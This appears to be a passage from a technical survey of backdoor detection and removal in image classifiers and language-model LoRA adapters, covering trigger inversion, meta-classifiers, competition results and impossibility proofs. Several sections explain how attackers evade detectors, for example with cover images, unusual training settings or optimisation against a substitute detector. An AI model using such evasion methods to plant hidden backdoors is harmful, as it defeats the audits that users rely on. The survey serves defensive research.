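Here $D_s$ is the set of clean images of class $s$, and $\pi$ is the share of them that must switch, normally 80%. The perturbation starts at zero and grows until that share of the images has switched. Ten classes require 90 searches, one for each ordered pair, but each search uses the images of only one class. The whole scan took 698 seconds per model, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse.

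The test that follows takes account of the number of searches. It works with reciprocals, so that a very small perturbation becomes a very large number $r$. If there is only one target class, at most nine of the 90 pairs can involve the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues therefore fit a distribution $G$ to the 81 smallest values, allowing for the fact that they have cut off the top, and compute the chance that the largest of 90 harmless values would be as large as the one they see:

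$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{90}$$

If only one harmless pair in a thousand would produce such a value, $p$ is 8.6%, and the model passes at the usual 5% threshold. If only one in ten thousand would, $p$ is 0.9%, and the model fails. Leaving out the top nine values is essential, because Xiang and colleagues detected only about half of the backdoored models when they fitted the distribution to all 90.

They tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean images, 100 per class, that were not used in training. Two groups of models had a backdoor that made them classify cars as trucks. In a third group, the trigger made the models classify images from all nine other classes as trucks. Each group had 25 models.

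| Models | Pair search | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four altered pixels, one source class: detected | 92% | 36% |
| Faint chessboard, one source class: detected | 92% | 16% |
| Faint chessboard, nine source classes: detected | 100% | 100% |
| Clean models: wrongly flagged | 0% | 16% |

The two chessboard groups have the same type of pattern at the same strength, so Neural Cleanse can evidently handle the pattern. It fails on the single-source backdoor because it searches for a change that works on every class, and the attacker trained one that only had to work on cars. Requiring Neural Cleanse to move only 50% of images, instead of 80%, didn't raise either single-source detection rate.

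### Triggers that escape the search

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) show how an attacker can exploit this. They first poisoned a traffic-sign model with triggered images from just one class. The backdoor still spread to other classes, and the model assigned the target label to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. They then added "cover" images, which come from other classes and carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These trained the model to respond to the trigger only on images from the source class. With 2% of the training data poisoned and another 0.1% used as cover, the trigger worked on 97% of source images but only 12.1% of images from other classes. The attacker's trigger then falls far short of the 99% success rate that Neural Cleanse requires, and any patch that does reach 99% will be larger.

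A pair search should still find such a trigger, because it tests each source class separately. Wang and colleagues also suggest this remedy, and it worked on the one pair of digits they tried. The pair search of Xiang and colleagues assumes that the trigger is a faint perturbation. It can miss a visible object, such as a pair of glasses on a face, because the object can be larger than the changes needed to cause misclassification in clean pairs. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* presents the same researchers' separate detector for visible triggers, which makes no assumption about the trigger's shape or position, or about how many source classes the attacker chose.

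Trigger size also limits Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square on traffic signs, and beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the mask that Neural Cleanse recovered for it no longer stood out. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face model with 1,283 labels, where clean labels are harder to reach.

The outlier test also needs most labels to be clean. On traffic signs it became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had their own triggers, although each search still recovered the right patch, and a defender who looked at the patches would have noticed the triggers. An attacker can also give one label several triggers. When Wang and colleagues used nine squares in different positions, a single run found only one, but three rounds of detection and removal brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

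Some triggers are changes of style, such as a photographic filter, rather than fixed patterns of pixels. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that existing methods miss these backdoors because different pixels change in each image. Their method, FeatureRE, also constrains the search in the model's internal features, and Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%. For text, where words can't change gradually, methods such as PICCOLO and DBS search over weighted mixtures of words.

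An attacker can also make the search harder. Reese and colleagues report that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around a triggered input, so a nearly correct trigger already works to some extent and the search can improve it gradually. The GRASP attack trains the model so that nearly correct triggers have much less effect. The actual trigger still works, but the search has little to guide it there.

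Despite these limits, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, although results varied widely between teams. In three of the image-classification rounds, the team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts achieved AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92, while the Indiana University team, which also used trigger inversion, achieved 0.61 to 0.71.

### Patches that work on clean models

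A small patch can change a model's answer even if nobody planted a backdoor. Universal adversarial perturbations, for example, are single changes that make a clean model misclassify many different images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case in which Neural Cleanse, applied to CIFAR-10, reconstructed a "trigger" for the unpoisoned class "airplane", and the trigger looked like an airplane. The paper proposes repairing the model and testing the reconstructed trigger again. A trigger that exploited a backdoor should stop working, while one that looks like an airplane should still make the repaired model predict "airplane".

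Ex-Ray, which Reese and colleagues describe, instead compares the patch with the normal differences between two classes. Suppose a patch makes a model classify horses as deer. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of internal neurons for which swapping activations between horse and deer images makes the model classify the horses as deer and the deer as horses. These neurons encode what the model normally uses to tell the two animals apart. If the patch acts through mostly the same neurons, perhaps because it resembles antlers, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. This requires clean images of both classes. Adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy by 25%.

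The TrojAI report calls such weaknesses "natural trojans" and traces them to shortcuts in the training data, such as cows that always stand on grass. A team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which calls them "natural vulnerabilities", looked for them by collecting the clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misjudged. In most rounds these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have stronger adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs), and in one round half of them came from the same dataset of grocery reviews. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same settings were not misjudged as often, so the cause remains unclear.

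The laboratory then attacked clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers directly, optimising patches of three sizes placed either on the sign or in the background. Large background patches nearly always worked on both kinds of model. Small patches on the sign, the same size as the attackers' triggers, distinguished the two somewhat better, because only backdoored models had a long tail of very high success rates. This tail came from the planted backdoors. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the attacker's target label. Without the rediscovered triggers, success rates were similar on clean and backdoored models.

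A patch that fools the model is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless it is also unusually small or reliable. In object detectors, the difference in patch success rates between clean and backdoored models can be small. Reese and colleagues note that patches on clean models can exceed a 50% success rate, while the patches that inversion recovers from backdoored models often reach only 50% to 70%. A patch that fools the model is a security problem for the buyer even if nobody planted it, but a buyer who rejected every model with this weakness might have none left.

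### How many images, and whether they need labels

Detection by inversion works with few images. Xiang and colleagues varied the size of the reference set for the models with four altered pixels. They detected more than 80% of the backdoors with ten images per class, and the rate levelled off above 25. The attacker had 5,000 images per class and used 1,000 poisoned ones. In their test-set experiment, Wang and colleagues had only 325 reference images of 65 people for one of the face models, an average of five per person.

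There has to be a lower limit on the number of images, because a perturbation that only has to change the predicted class of four images out of five can exploit features peculiar to those images. Clean pairs would then also need very little change, and the backdoored pair would stand out less.

Labels play a small part in detection. Neural Cleanse uses them only to leave out images that already belong to the candidate class, and the pair search uses them to sort images into source classes. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a defender with unlabelled images could sort them by the model's predictions. They didn't test this, but the CIFAR-10 models were about 91% accurate, so most images would be sorted correctly. One variant they did test comes close, using only images whose labels match the model's predictions. It detected 24 of the 25 models with four altered pixels, while the standard version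 detected 23.

Removal generally requires more of both. In the main removal method of Neural Cleanse, the defender adds the recovered patch to some images and trains the model to label them correctly. Wang and colleagues did this with 10% of the original training data (all of it for the smallest dataset), adding the patch to a fifth of the images and making one pass over the sample. In all six models, the attack success rate fell below 7% and accuracy dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points. But the images came from the attacker's training data, so the removal results, unlike the detection results, were not obtained in the separate-data setting.

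### Images from a different source

Detection and removal also differ in how they are affected when the defender's images don't resemble the training data. Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier detected small triggers less accurately when lookalike classes replaced the original ones. With trigger inversion, unfamiliar images should affect the clean labels more than the infected one. The model is less sure of such images, so a smaller patch may be enough to move them to any label, and the infected label's patch would then be less of an outlier.

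*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares reference sets for backdoor removal. It keeps 5% of each training set away from the attacker as the defender's reference set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. It then replaces this set with the same number of other images: photographs with altered brightness, synthetic images from generative models, or ImageNet pictures reduced to the same dimensions. The table shows the results of removing a BadNets backdoor by three methods: plain fine-tuning; FT-SAM, a variant with a different optimisation procedure; and NPD, which inserts a small extra layer to suppress the trigger's effect. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

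| Reference images (removal, CIFAR-10) | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 88.7% / 1.9% | 90.2% / 1.2% | 87.9% / 0.2% |
| Altered brightness | 88.2% / 1.6% | 89.7% / 1.6% | 87.6% / 0.4% |
| Synthetic | 86.2% / 3.2% | 87.8% / 0.8% | 87.3% / 1.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.4% / 1.7% | 79.7% / 0.8% | 84.3% / 0.1% |

The backdoor nearly disappears in every cell, and the unfamiliar images cost accuracy instead. Using ImageNet pictures lowers accuracy by 12.3 points with plain fine-tuning but only 3.5 with NPD, which changes the model less. (Wang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on clean images alone left their BadNets backdoors more than 93% effective. They made only one pass over the data, which may explain the difference.)

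Unfamiliar images can even help. Against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, plain fine-tuning worked poorly with images the model had seen in training and better with new ones. Wei and colleagues think unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point. But they found no general rule, because the success rate of some attacks became more erratic with unfamiliar images.

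Wei and colleagues also propose a correction in which the defender slightly changes each reference image before fine-tuning, by at most 0.1 per pixel, so that the suspect model classifies it more confidently as its correct label. The model then responds to the image more as it would to training data. With ImageNet pictures, this raised the accuracy of plain fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%. Because a backdoored model guides the changes, they could add the trigger to the images. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the changes for this reason and report no sign of the problem, although the attack success rate for FT-SAM rose slightly, from 0.8% to 1.3%.

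Average accuracy may hide some of the damage caused by removing a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired a model with 100 classes. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three runs. If the classes are equally common, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, which small gains in other classes can easily offset. After such a repair, a traffic-sign model could pass its acceptance test while misclassifying an additional quarter of all stop signs.

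### Images that the attacker has touched

The reference set may not be clean, particularly if it came from the attacker along with the model, as in the scenario of Popovic and colleagues. For detection by inversion, a few triggered images should do little harm. If ten of 100 car images carry a trigger that turns cars into trucks, the model already classifies those ten as trucks. The pair search then has to move only 70 more to reach 80%, which makes the backdoored pair stand out more. An optional correction for classes that the model often confuses would cancel some of this effect. If the attacker has also labelled the ten images as trucks, they aren't among the car images, so that search doesn't use them.

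An attacker who knows the method would do better to leave images out. If the set contains no cars, the defender can't search for a trigger that turns cars into trucks. This might not hide an ordinary backdoor, because triggers tend to work on similar classes too. When Xiang and colleagues' detector identified the wrong source class, the real trigger worked on more than 88% of that class's images. Cover images, as used in Tang and colleagues' attack, would leave much less of this spillover to detect. A defender can at least check whether every class is present.

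Contamination is more dangerous for removal, because fine-tuning on triggered images with the attacker's labels teaches the model the backdoor again. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, only 200 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set, produced a backdoor that worked on 99.6% of the source class. A reference set of 2,500 images drawn from data with a 10% poisoning rate would contain about 250 poisoned images. Wei and colleagues drew one of their reference sets from the poisoned training data, but they knew which images were poisoned and excluded them all. The results for that set are therefore an upper limit that assumes a perfect filter, and they don't show the effect of missing a few poisoned images.

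### No images at all

A defender with no images from the task might still be able to run the search on unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the model's classes, and the model assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target label. This held even when all the poisoned images had come from one class, so an ordinary trigger also works on images that aren't traffic signs. The clean labels are again the difficulty, because nothing ties a random image to its current label and a small patch may be enough to move it to any other. The method also wouldn't suit a backdoor with cover images, where the trigger works only on images from the source class.

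*MM-BD* avoids the problem by dropping the patch. For each class $c$, it searches for the input on which the model prefers that class by the widest margin:

$$\max_x\ \Big[z_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}z_k(x)\Big]$$

where $z_k(x)$ is the model's raw score for class $k$. The search starts from random inputs, so detection uses no images. The small clean sample that this defender can collect serves to remove the backdoor afterwards. Training on a trigger that always goes with the same label tends to push that label's score up and the others down, so the target class should have an unusually large maximum margin. This doesn't depend on the trigger's size or shape, or on whether it is a pattern of pixels. The method still looks for one unusual class among many, however, and an attacker who infected a large share of the labels could probably hide from it just as from Neural Cleanse.

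A defender without photographs can generate images to use for removing a backdoor. The synthetic images of Wei and colleagues worked nearly as well as real ones on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, accuracy after removing a BadNets backdoor with FT-SAM was 90.1%, or 96.6% with the correction. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the attack success rate fell to 0.04%, but accuracy was 15.4%, and at most 39.6% with the correction. If the generator was trained on images of the same classes, the defender is still relying on somebody else's clean data.

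## What the defender cannot know about the attack

A defender can have different examples from the attacker's and still know most of what matters about the attack. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share online to adapt a large language model to a task. The detector uses 20 statistics of an adapter's weights. For each of three base models, they fitted it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and it correctly classified all 100 new test adapters, half of them backdoored. The test adapters came from new random seeds, but the backdoored ones had the same two triggers (a rare token and a short phrase) and the same range of poisoning rates as those used for fitting. The clean ones also used datasets that the detector had already learned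 from. The result does not show how well the detector would work on a third trigger.

Many experiments, including the main tests of MNTD, have this weakness to some degree. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* follows MNTD to build its 288 test models, sampling the trigger's pattern, size and position and the poisoning rate from one predefined space. The sampled attacks vary only within limits the researcher sets, and a real attacker can use a trigger or poisoning rate outside those limits.

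Popovic and colleagues allow their attacker five types of trigger, from patches to warped images, and any architecture or method of planting the backdoor. The defender doesn't know the type of trigger, how the attacker trained the model, or whether the attacker designed the backdoor to escape this particular detector. An experiment can hide any one of these from the defender but reveal the other two.

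### Unfamiliar triggers

*PEFTGuard* (2024) tests a detector on kinds of trigger that were absent from its training data. The detector is a neural network that reads the weights of LoRA adapters, here for a Llama-2-7B model that sorts news items by topic. Each backdoored adapter responds to one of four kinds of trigger: a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure, or a biblical style of writing. The table gives accuracy and AUC for each combination of training and test triggers. The last row is for detectors trained on the three kinds of trigger not used in the test.

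| Trained on | Sentence | Rare word | Structure | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 98% / 1.00 | 54% / 0.85 | 54% / 0.89 | 64% / 0.97 |
| Rare word | 50% / 0.67 | 100% / 1.00 | 50% / 0.72 | 50% / 0.66 |
| Structure | 61% / 0.85 | 57% / 0.83 | 99% / 1.00 | 95% / 0.99 |
| Style | 50% / 0.72 | 50% / 0.80 | 50% / 0.85 | 100% / 1.00 |
| The other three | 93% / 0.92 | 90% / 0.95 | 91% / 0.99 | 95% / 0.99 |

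A detector trained on one kind of trigger is nearly perfect on that kind but close to chance on most others. The AUCs are better than the accuracies, so the scores still contain information about the unfamiliar backdoors, but the threshold is set wrongly for them. An accuracy of exactly 50% suggests that the detector gave every adapter the same label.

Training on three kinds of trigger largely solves the problem in this test. The detectors in the last row also use a different training objective and average the weights of several classifiers, so the variety of triggers may not account for all of the improvement. All the attacks use a poisoning rate of 5%, so the defender knows the rate even though the trigger is hidden.

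Unfamiliar triggers have reduced detectors' accuracy less on images. MNTD still performed well when the triggers were apples, hearts and other shapes outside the defender's training mixture. *Odyssey* (2020) reports that its detector lost only about 2% in accuracy when photographic filters replaced the triggers it was trained on.

The TrojAI organisers ran a broader check, in which more than the triggers could change. As Reese and colleagues describe, they ran the detectors submitted to each of three successive image-classification rounds on the models of the other two. The Purdue and Rutgers team's August 2020 detectors did well on that round, but worked only a little on the December 2020 models and poorly on those of February 2021. Its February 2021 detectors did well on that round and on August 2020, and reasonably on December 2020. The organisers count this broader performance as a success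 of the programme. But the team had already worked with the two earlier rounds by February 2021, so only the tests of its August 2020 detectors on later rounds, where they did poorly, involved attacks that their designers had not met.

Trigger inversion doesn't learn from backdoored examples, but it also depends on a guess about the trigger. Its failures with large triggers and changes of style show this dependence.

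### Unfamiliar training

An attacker can use a familiar trigger but change how intensely the model trains on it. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough to escape detection in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They argue that benchmark builders choose training settings that make backdoors effective and quick to produce. An attacker, however, needs to train the model only once and gains little from improving a backdoor that already works often enough, so they can use unusual settings if these make the backdoor harder to find.

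Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. They trained it to judge either whether a movie review is positive (the SST-2 dataset) or whether a text is hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained models for each combination of dataset and trigger at three intensities. The last two rows of the table give the range over both datasets and all three triggers.

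| | Moderate | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Training stops | at 70% attack success | after 200 passes | at 70% attack success |
| Clean accuracy | 92–95% | 91–95% | 92–95% |
| Attack success rate | 75–98% | 75–100% | 74–91% |

Clean accuracy is almost the same throughout, so an ordinary acceptance test would not distinguish the three.

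Yan and colleagues tried three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third is a meta-classifier that feeds five statistics of each layer's weights (minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation) to a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. They trained the meta-classifier on 80 models and tuned it on another 20, half of them backdoored, with training settings from the ranges that TrojAI uses.

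The detectors were first tested on an existing benchmark, the 140 sentiment classifiers of TrojAI's round 9, half of which have backdoors. All three worked by the usual standards. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 96% of the clean ones, DBS caught 69% and cleared 83%, and the meta-classifier caught 69% and cleared 100%.

Aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 settings (two datasets, three triggers and three detectors). On HSOL, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. Aggressive training worked better against DBS and the meta-classifier, and conservative training worked better against PICCOLO. The count of 12 may understate the effect, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained SST-2 models, so its detection rate there could hardly fall further.

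The attacker didn't have to go far from the usual settings. TrojAI samples learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004 and poisoning rates between 1% and 10%. The aggressive learning rate is just above TrojAI's range, and the conservative learning rate and poisoning rate are half the lower limits. Two hundred passes over the data are probably a bigger departure. TrojAI's 420 language models in this collection contain 197 different trigger phrases, but variety in triggers doesn't imply variety in training.

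Yan and colleagues explain the detectors' failures with a case study of the sentence trigger. Around the true trigger of a conservatively trained model, the loss still falls towards the trigger, so trigger inversion could reach it. But the loss at the trigger is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 for moderate training, so a detector would probably not recognise it as a trigger. A loss of 5.0 is surprisingly high, because in a task with two classes, any input that the model assigns to the target label has a loss below 0.7, and these backdoors work on at least 74% of triggered inputs. Either the inputs on which the backdoor fails have extremely high losses, or the trigger works less well in the form in which the search inserts it.

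Training aggressively, with a higher learning rate and for longer, causes the opposite problem. The model responds so specifically to the exact trigger that the loss is nearly flat over a wide region around it, and the search has no slope to follow. The GRASP attack has a similar effect but works by altering the training data.

The meta-classifier fails for a different reason. Aggressive training moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, and the resulting features lie far from those of the backdoored models in the defender's collection. The random forest has learned only the boundary between the clean and backdoored models it was given, so it can label a model far from both as either clean or backdoored. MNTD makes the reverse error, flagging clean models as backdoored, when they are trained for longer than usual. Yan and colleagues suggest varying the training of the shadow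 models, which might help with both errors, but they didn't try it.

The study tests only data-poisoning attacks on classification tasks, using one victim model that is tiny by current standards. It therefore doesn't show what happens when a backdoor makes a large model write something harmful. The controlled experiments measure only the share of backdoored models caught, so they don't show whether detectors would wrongly flag clean models with the same unusual training. One model is still enough to show that a good benchmark score can depend on the attacker's training settings.

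Reese and colleagues report a related test on larger models. A backdoor had to work reliably to enter a TrojAI round, and the organisers also ran the submitted detectors on models whose backdoors had fallen short. In a question-answering round, these weak backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure for which the entry requirement was 0.75, but the median loss in AUC was under 0.05. In a round with large language models, four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the official models. On 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, these detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise figures, but the perfect scores evidently didn't carry over to weaker backdoors.

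The backdoor's trace also fades at lower poisoning rates in the LoRA adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. They looked for the backdoor's output word among the 20 words most strongly associated with the main direction of an adapter's weight change. In Llama adapters, the word ranked about fifth on average at a 5% poisoning rate and was nearly always missing from the list at 1%. Their detector, which uses other statistics, still caught every backdoored test adapter, but they had trained it on adapters with the same range of poisoning rates.

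Other training choices can matter more than the trigger. *PEFTGuard* trained a detector on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on adapters made by four related methods. Its accuracy was at least 99% on three of them but 50% on the fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the size of the weight update during training. The AUC on AdaLoRA was 0.000, meaning that the detector ranked every clean adapter above every backdoored one. Reversing the scores would have given a perfect detector, but a defender without labelled AdaLoRA adapters could not know that. *Odyssey* similarly reports that its detector, whose performance barely dropped on new triggers, did worst on adversarially trained models from TrojAI. It had only five images per class there, which may explain part of the loss.

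### An attacker who knows the detector

None of these attackers took the detector into account while training. An adaptive attacker does: this attacker knows the detection method and trains the backdoor to escape it. Xu and colleagues consider the strongest version, in which the attacker has a copy of MNTD's tuned queries $X$ and its meta-classifier with parameters $\theta$. The attacker then trains the model $f$ on two goals at once:

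$$\min_f\ L_{\text{train}}(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{META}\big(\mathcal{R}_f(X);\theta\big)$$

The first term is small when the model does what the attacker wants on clean and triggered inputs. The second is the detector's suspicion score for the model, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The attacker can lower this score with the same kind of calculation the defender used to tune the queries, but adjusting the model's weights instead. This defeats the plain version of MNTD while barely reducing clean accuracy or attack success.

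An attacker without an exact copy of the detector can train a substitute. In a test in *PEFTGuard*, the attacker trained another detector on the same public collection of adapters, then made small changes to a backdoored adapter's weights until the substitute classified it as clean. Random noise never fooled the real detector, but changes guided by the substitute did. In one version, 65% of the altered adapters evaded the real detector, with clean accuracy unchanged and an average attack success rate of 79%. Stronger changes let all of them evade it but reduced the success rate to less than half. *PEFTGuard* treats this loss of attack success as a considerable drawback for the attacker. That seems right for the stronger changes, but a backdoor that works 79% of the time would have passed the 70% threshold of Yan and colleagues.

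Many detectors have not been tested this way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say that they assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, and that robustness to one who does is an open problem.

### Drawing part of the detector at random

Xu and colleagues respond by making part of the detector unpredictable. Instead of tuning the queries and the meta-classifier together, the defender fills the meta-classifier with random numbers $\theta_0$ from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed, and tunes only the queries:

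$$X^*(\theta_0)=\arg\min_X\ \sum_i L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta_0),\,b_i\big)$$

A meta-classifier with random weights is useless by itself, since it combines the model's outputs arbitrarily. But the defender can adjust the queries until the combined output is high for the backdoored shadow models and low for the clean ones. Different random weights lead to different queries. The defender can draw new weights for every inspection without repeating the 14 hours of shadow training, because only the queries have to be tuned again. Training the plain meta-classifier, including its queries, takes about two minutes.

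The attacker in this test knows the entire method but not the defender's random draw. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker's best option is to make a separate draw, tune queries for it, and train a backdoor that escapes the resulting detector. They then check whether the backdoor also escapes the defender's detector.

Attempts to evade the randomised detector usually fail. Over the nine combinations of task and trigger, the average AUC without evasion is 0.97 for the plain detector and 0.96 for the randomised one. Under attack, the randomised detector averages 0.89, ranging from 0.76 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10 to 0.97 for small triggers on the electricity data. Xu and colleagues write that attempts at evasion sometimes even make a backdoor easier to detect. Their figures don't support this, since the randomised detector's AUC is lower under attack in all nine combinations. In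 two of them it is still higher than the AUC of the plain detector, which was weaker on those tasks.

An average of 0.89 is also probably too optimistic, because the attacker trains against a single draw. An attacker who trained against many draws might find a backdoor that escapes most of them. A marketplace could safely use one draw for a whole batch of models, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but if it kept the same draw for months, an attacker could keep submitting altered models until one passed.

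### Why secret data protect less

A defender might try to avoid these problems by keeping the detector and its training data private. Xu and colleagues mention secrecy as a practical way to stop the attack on plain MNTD. In the separate-data setting, the attacker already doesn't know the defender's images, so the defender seems to get this protection without extra effort.

Keeping the defender's thousand images from the attacker gives less protection than it seems to, because the attacker only needs a detector that behaves like the defender's. The method is public, and the attacker has 25,000 images of the same kind on which to train shadow models and a meta-classifier. MNTD works only because models trained on the defender's sample resemble models trained on the attacker's. A detector built from the attacker's sample should therefore resemble the defender's, and a backdoor that escapes one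 has a good chance of escaping the other.

The attack on *PEFTGuard* supports part of this argument. The substitute and the real detector were trained separately, yet evasion carried over from one to the other. Because they shared training data, the test doesn't show how much protection secret data would have added. It does show that training a second detector separately isn't enough to make it different. Ordinary training probably leads both detectors to the same telltale features. A fixed random meta-classifier prevents this because each set of queries has to suit a different arbitrary combination of outputs.

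Secret data are also hard to replace. If the reference set leaked, the defender would have to collect new images and train thousands of new shadow models, and the new images would come from much the same distribution as the old ones. The defender can replace a leaked random draw in a few minutes. The AUC of 0.89 was measured against an attacker who knew everything except the draw, so it doesn't depend on the images staying secret.

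### Evasive trojans in the 2022 challenge

Randomness helps against a backdoor fitted to one particular detector, but not against one that leaves nothing in the model to detect. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 research competition of the same name, which tested how close attackers could get to an undetectable backdoor. In one track, teams had to plant prescribed backdoors in 200 small digit classifiers, and each backdoor had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers scored each entry by the highest AUC that any of three detectors achieved on it, so lower scores were better.

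Ordinary backdoors scored 0.94, and the three winning entries scored between 0.49 and 0.54. The measure was flawed because teams gained by pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, where reversing the scores would have exposed the backdoors again. But the third detector, MNTD, did no better than guessing, even though the organisers had trained it on labelled networks from the same entry it was tested on. Those networks reflected the trigger family, the training method and the attacker's response.

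In the final round, the organisers used one of the winning methods to make a new set of networks and invited teams to detect the backdoors. Neural Cleanse, MNTD and a third established detector scored between 0.49 and 0.60, while the three best new detectors scored between 0.997 and 1.00. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors gives no strong assurance of evading new ones. One of the two perfect scores came from a classifier that takes the network's weights as input, which suggests that the backdoors left traces in the weights even where MNTD found none in the outputs.

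The new detectors had an advantage because they were designed last, against an attack method that was already known. In the main detection track, where teams had labelled examples of the attack, the winning detector applied simple models to summary statistics of each layer's weights and reached an AUC of 0.9998. Yan and colleagues tested a meta-classifier adapted from that detector. Their defender had to guess how the attacker would train, and on HSOL a change in training intensity alone reduced the meta-classifier's detection rate to zero.

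## What can be proved about detection without the poisoned data

In experiments, every detector catches some attacks and misses others that its designers didn't try. A proof can cover all attacks or all detectors of a certain kind, but it holds only for the game it defines between attacker and defender. The best-known proofs favour the attacker, and those that favour the defender restrict the trigger, the model or the task.

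### A test between two hypotheses

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, describe a defender much like the one in the separate-data setting. Clean examples, each an image with its label, follow a distribution $P_0$, and poisoned ones follow another distribution $P_b$. The poisoning rate is $\gamma$. A fair coin decides which of two hypotheses is true:

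$$H_0:\ \text{the } N \text{ training examples come from } P_0$$

$$H_1:\ \text{they come from } (1-\gamma)P_0+\gamma P_b$$

A standard algorithm trains a model on these examples. The defender receives the model and $M$ more clean examples, which the attacker has never seen, and must determine how the coin landed. Random guessing is wrong half the time.

The defender first commits to a detector. Pichler and colleagues then look for the pair of distributions on which it does worst, among all pairs whose total variation distance is at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ might be 0.001. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so the requirement seems to favor the defender. If the distributions don't overlap and the defender knows both, 100 training examples at a 5% poisoning rate bring the error down to 0.3%, because the defender can fail only if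 all the examples happen to be clean.

A defender who doesn't know $P_b$ is far worse off. Let $|X|$ be the number of different examples that could exist, and let $L=\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$. To keep the error at or below $\alpha$ for every allowed pair, the defender needs a training set of at least this size:

$$N\ \ge\ -\frac{L}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{L^2}{4}+(\beta|X|-1)\,L}$$

To illustrate the formula, suppose that a million examples are possible and equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a thousand of them and draws all poisoned data from those. Each poisoned example could also have been a clean one, so the defender can't identify any of them individually. The only clue is repetition, because draws from a thousand values repeat sooner than draws from a million. To reach an error of 10%, the defender needs at least 40 training examples. For CIFAR-10, a thousandth of all possible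 images is still more than $10^{7000}$, so repeats practically never occur. The bound is about $10^{3697}$ training images, far more than the 50,000 in the dataset.

Of the datasets that Pichler and colleagues list, only Iris, a small table of flower measurements, meets the minimum size given by the formula. It has 150 entries, and the formula requires about 60. Detection may still fail on Iris, because meeting the minimum does not guarantee success. The size they give as sufficient is much larger. With only ten possible examples, no overlap and a 5% poisoning rate, it takes about 106,000 training examples to guarantee an error below 10%.

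The number of clean reference examples, $M$, doesn't appear in the bound. Pichler and colleagues prove the bound for a defender who has the entire training dataset, including any poisoned examples, and knows the clean distribution exactly. A defender with only the finished model and a few clean images can't do better. The obstacle is that the poisoned examples could look like anything, and giving this defender the attacker's data would not remove it.

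The theorem counts any sufficiently different distribution as a backdoor, even if the model learns nothing harmful from it. For example, the attacker's thousand examples might all have correct labels. Pichler and colleagues construct a harmful attack, but in a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane. The detector projects the points onto one direction and checks whether the result looks like clean data. An attacker who knows the direction replaces half the points with mislabelled ones, shifted so that their projections look normal. This moves the classifier's boundary, but the detector finds nothing unusual.

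Pichler and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out detection in specific scenarios. They conclude that a detector must assume something about the data or the attacker's strategy. Practical detectors already do this. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small patch. Pichler and colleagues also show that if unusual datasets of the kind in question are learnable from clean samples alone, a defender with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one who knows both distributions. But this defender also needs the training dataset, so the result doesn't help in the separate-data setting.

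### Backdoors protected by cryptography

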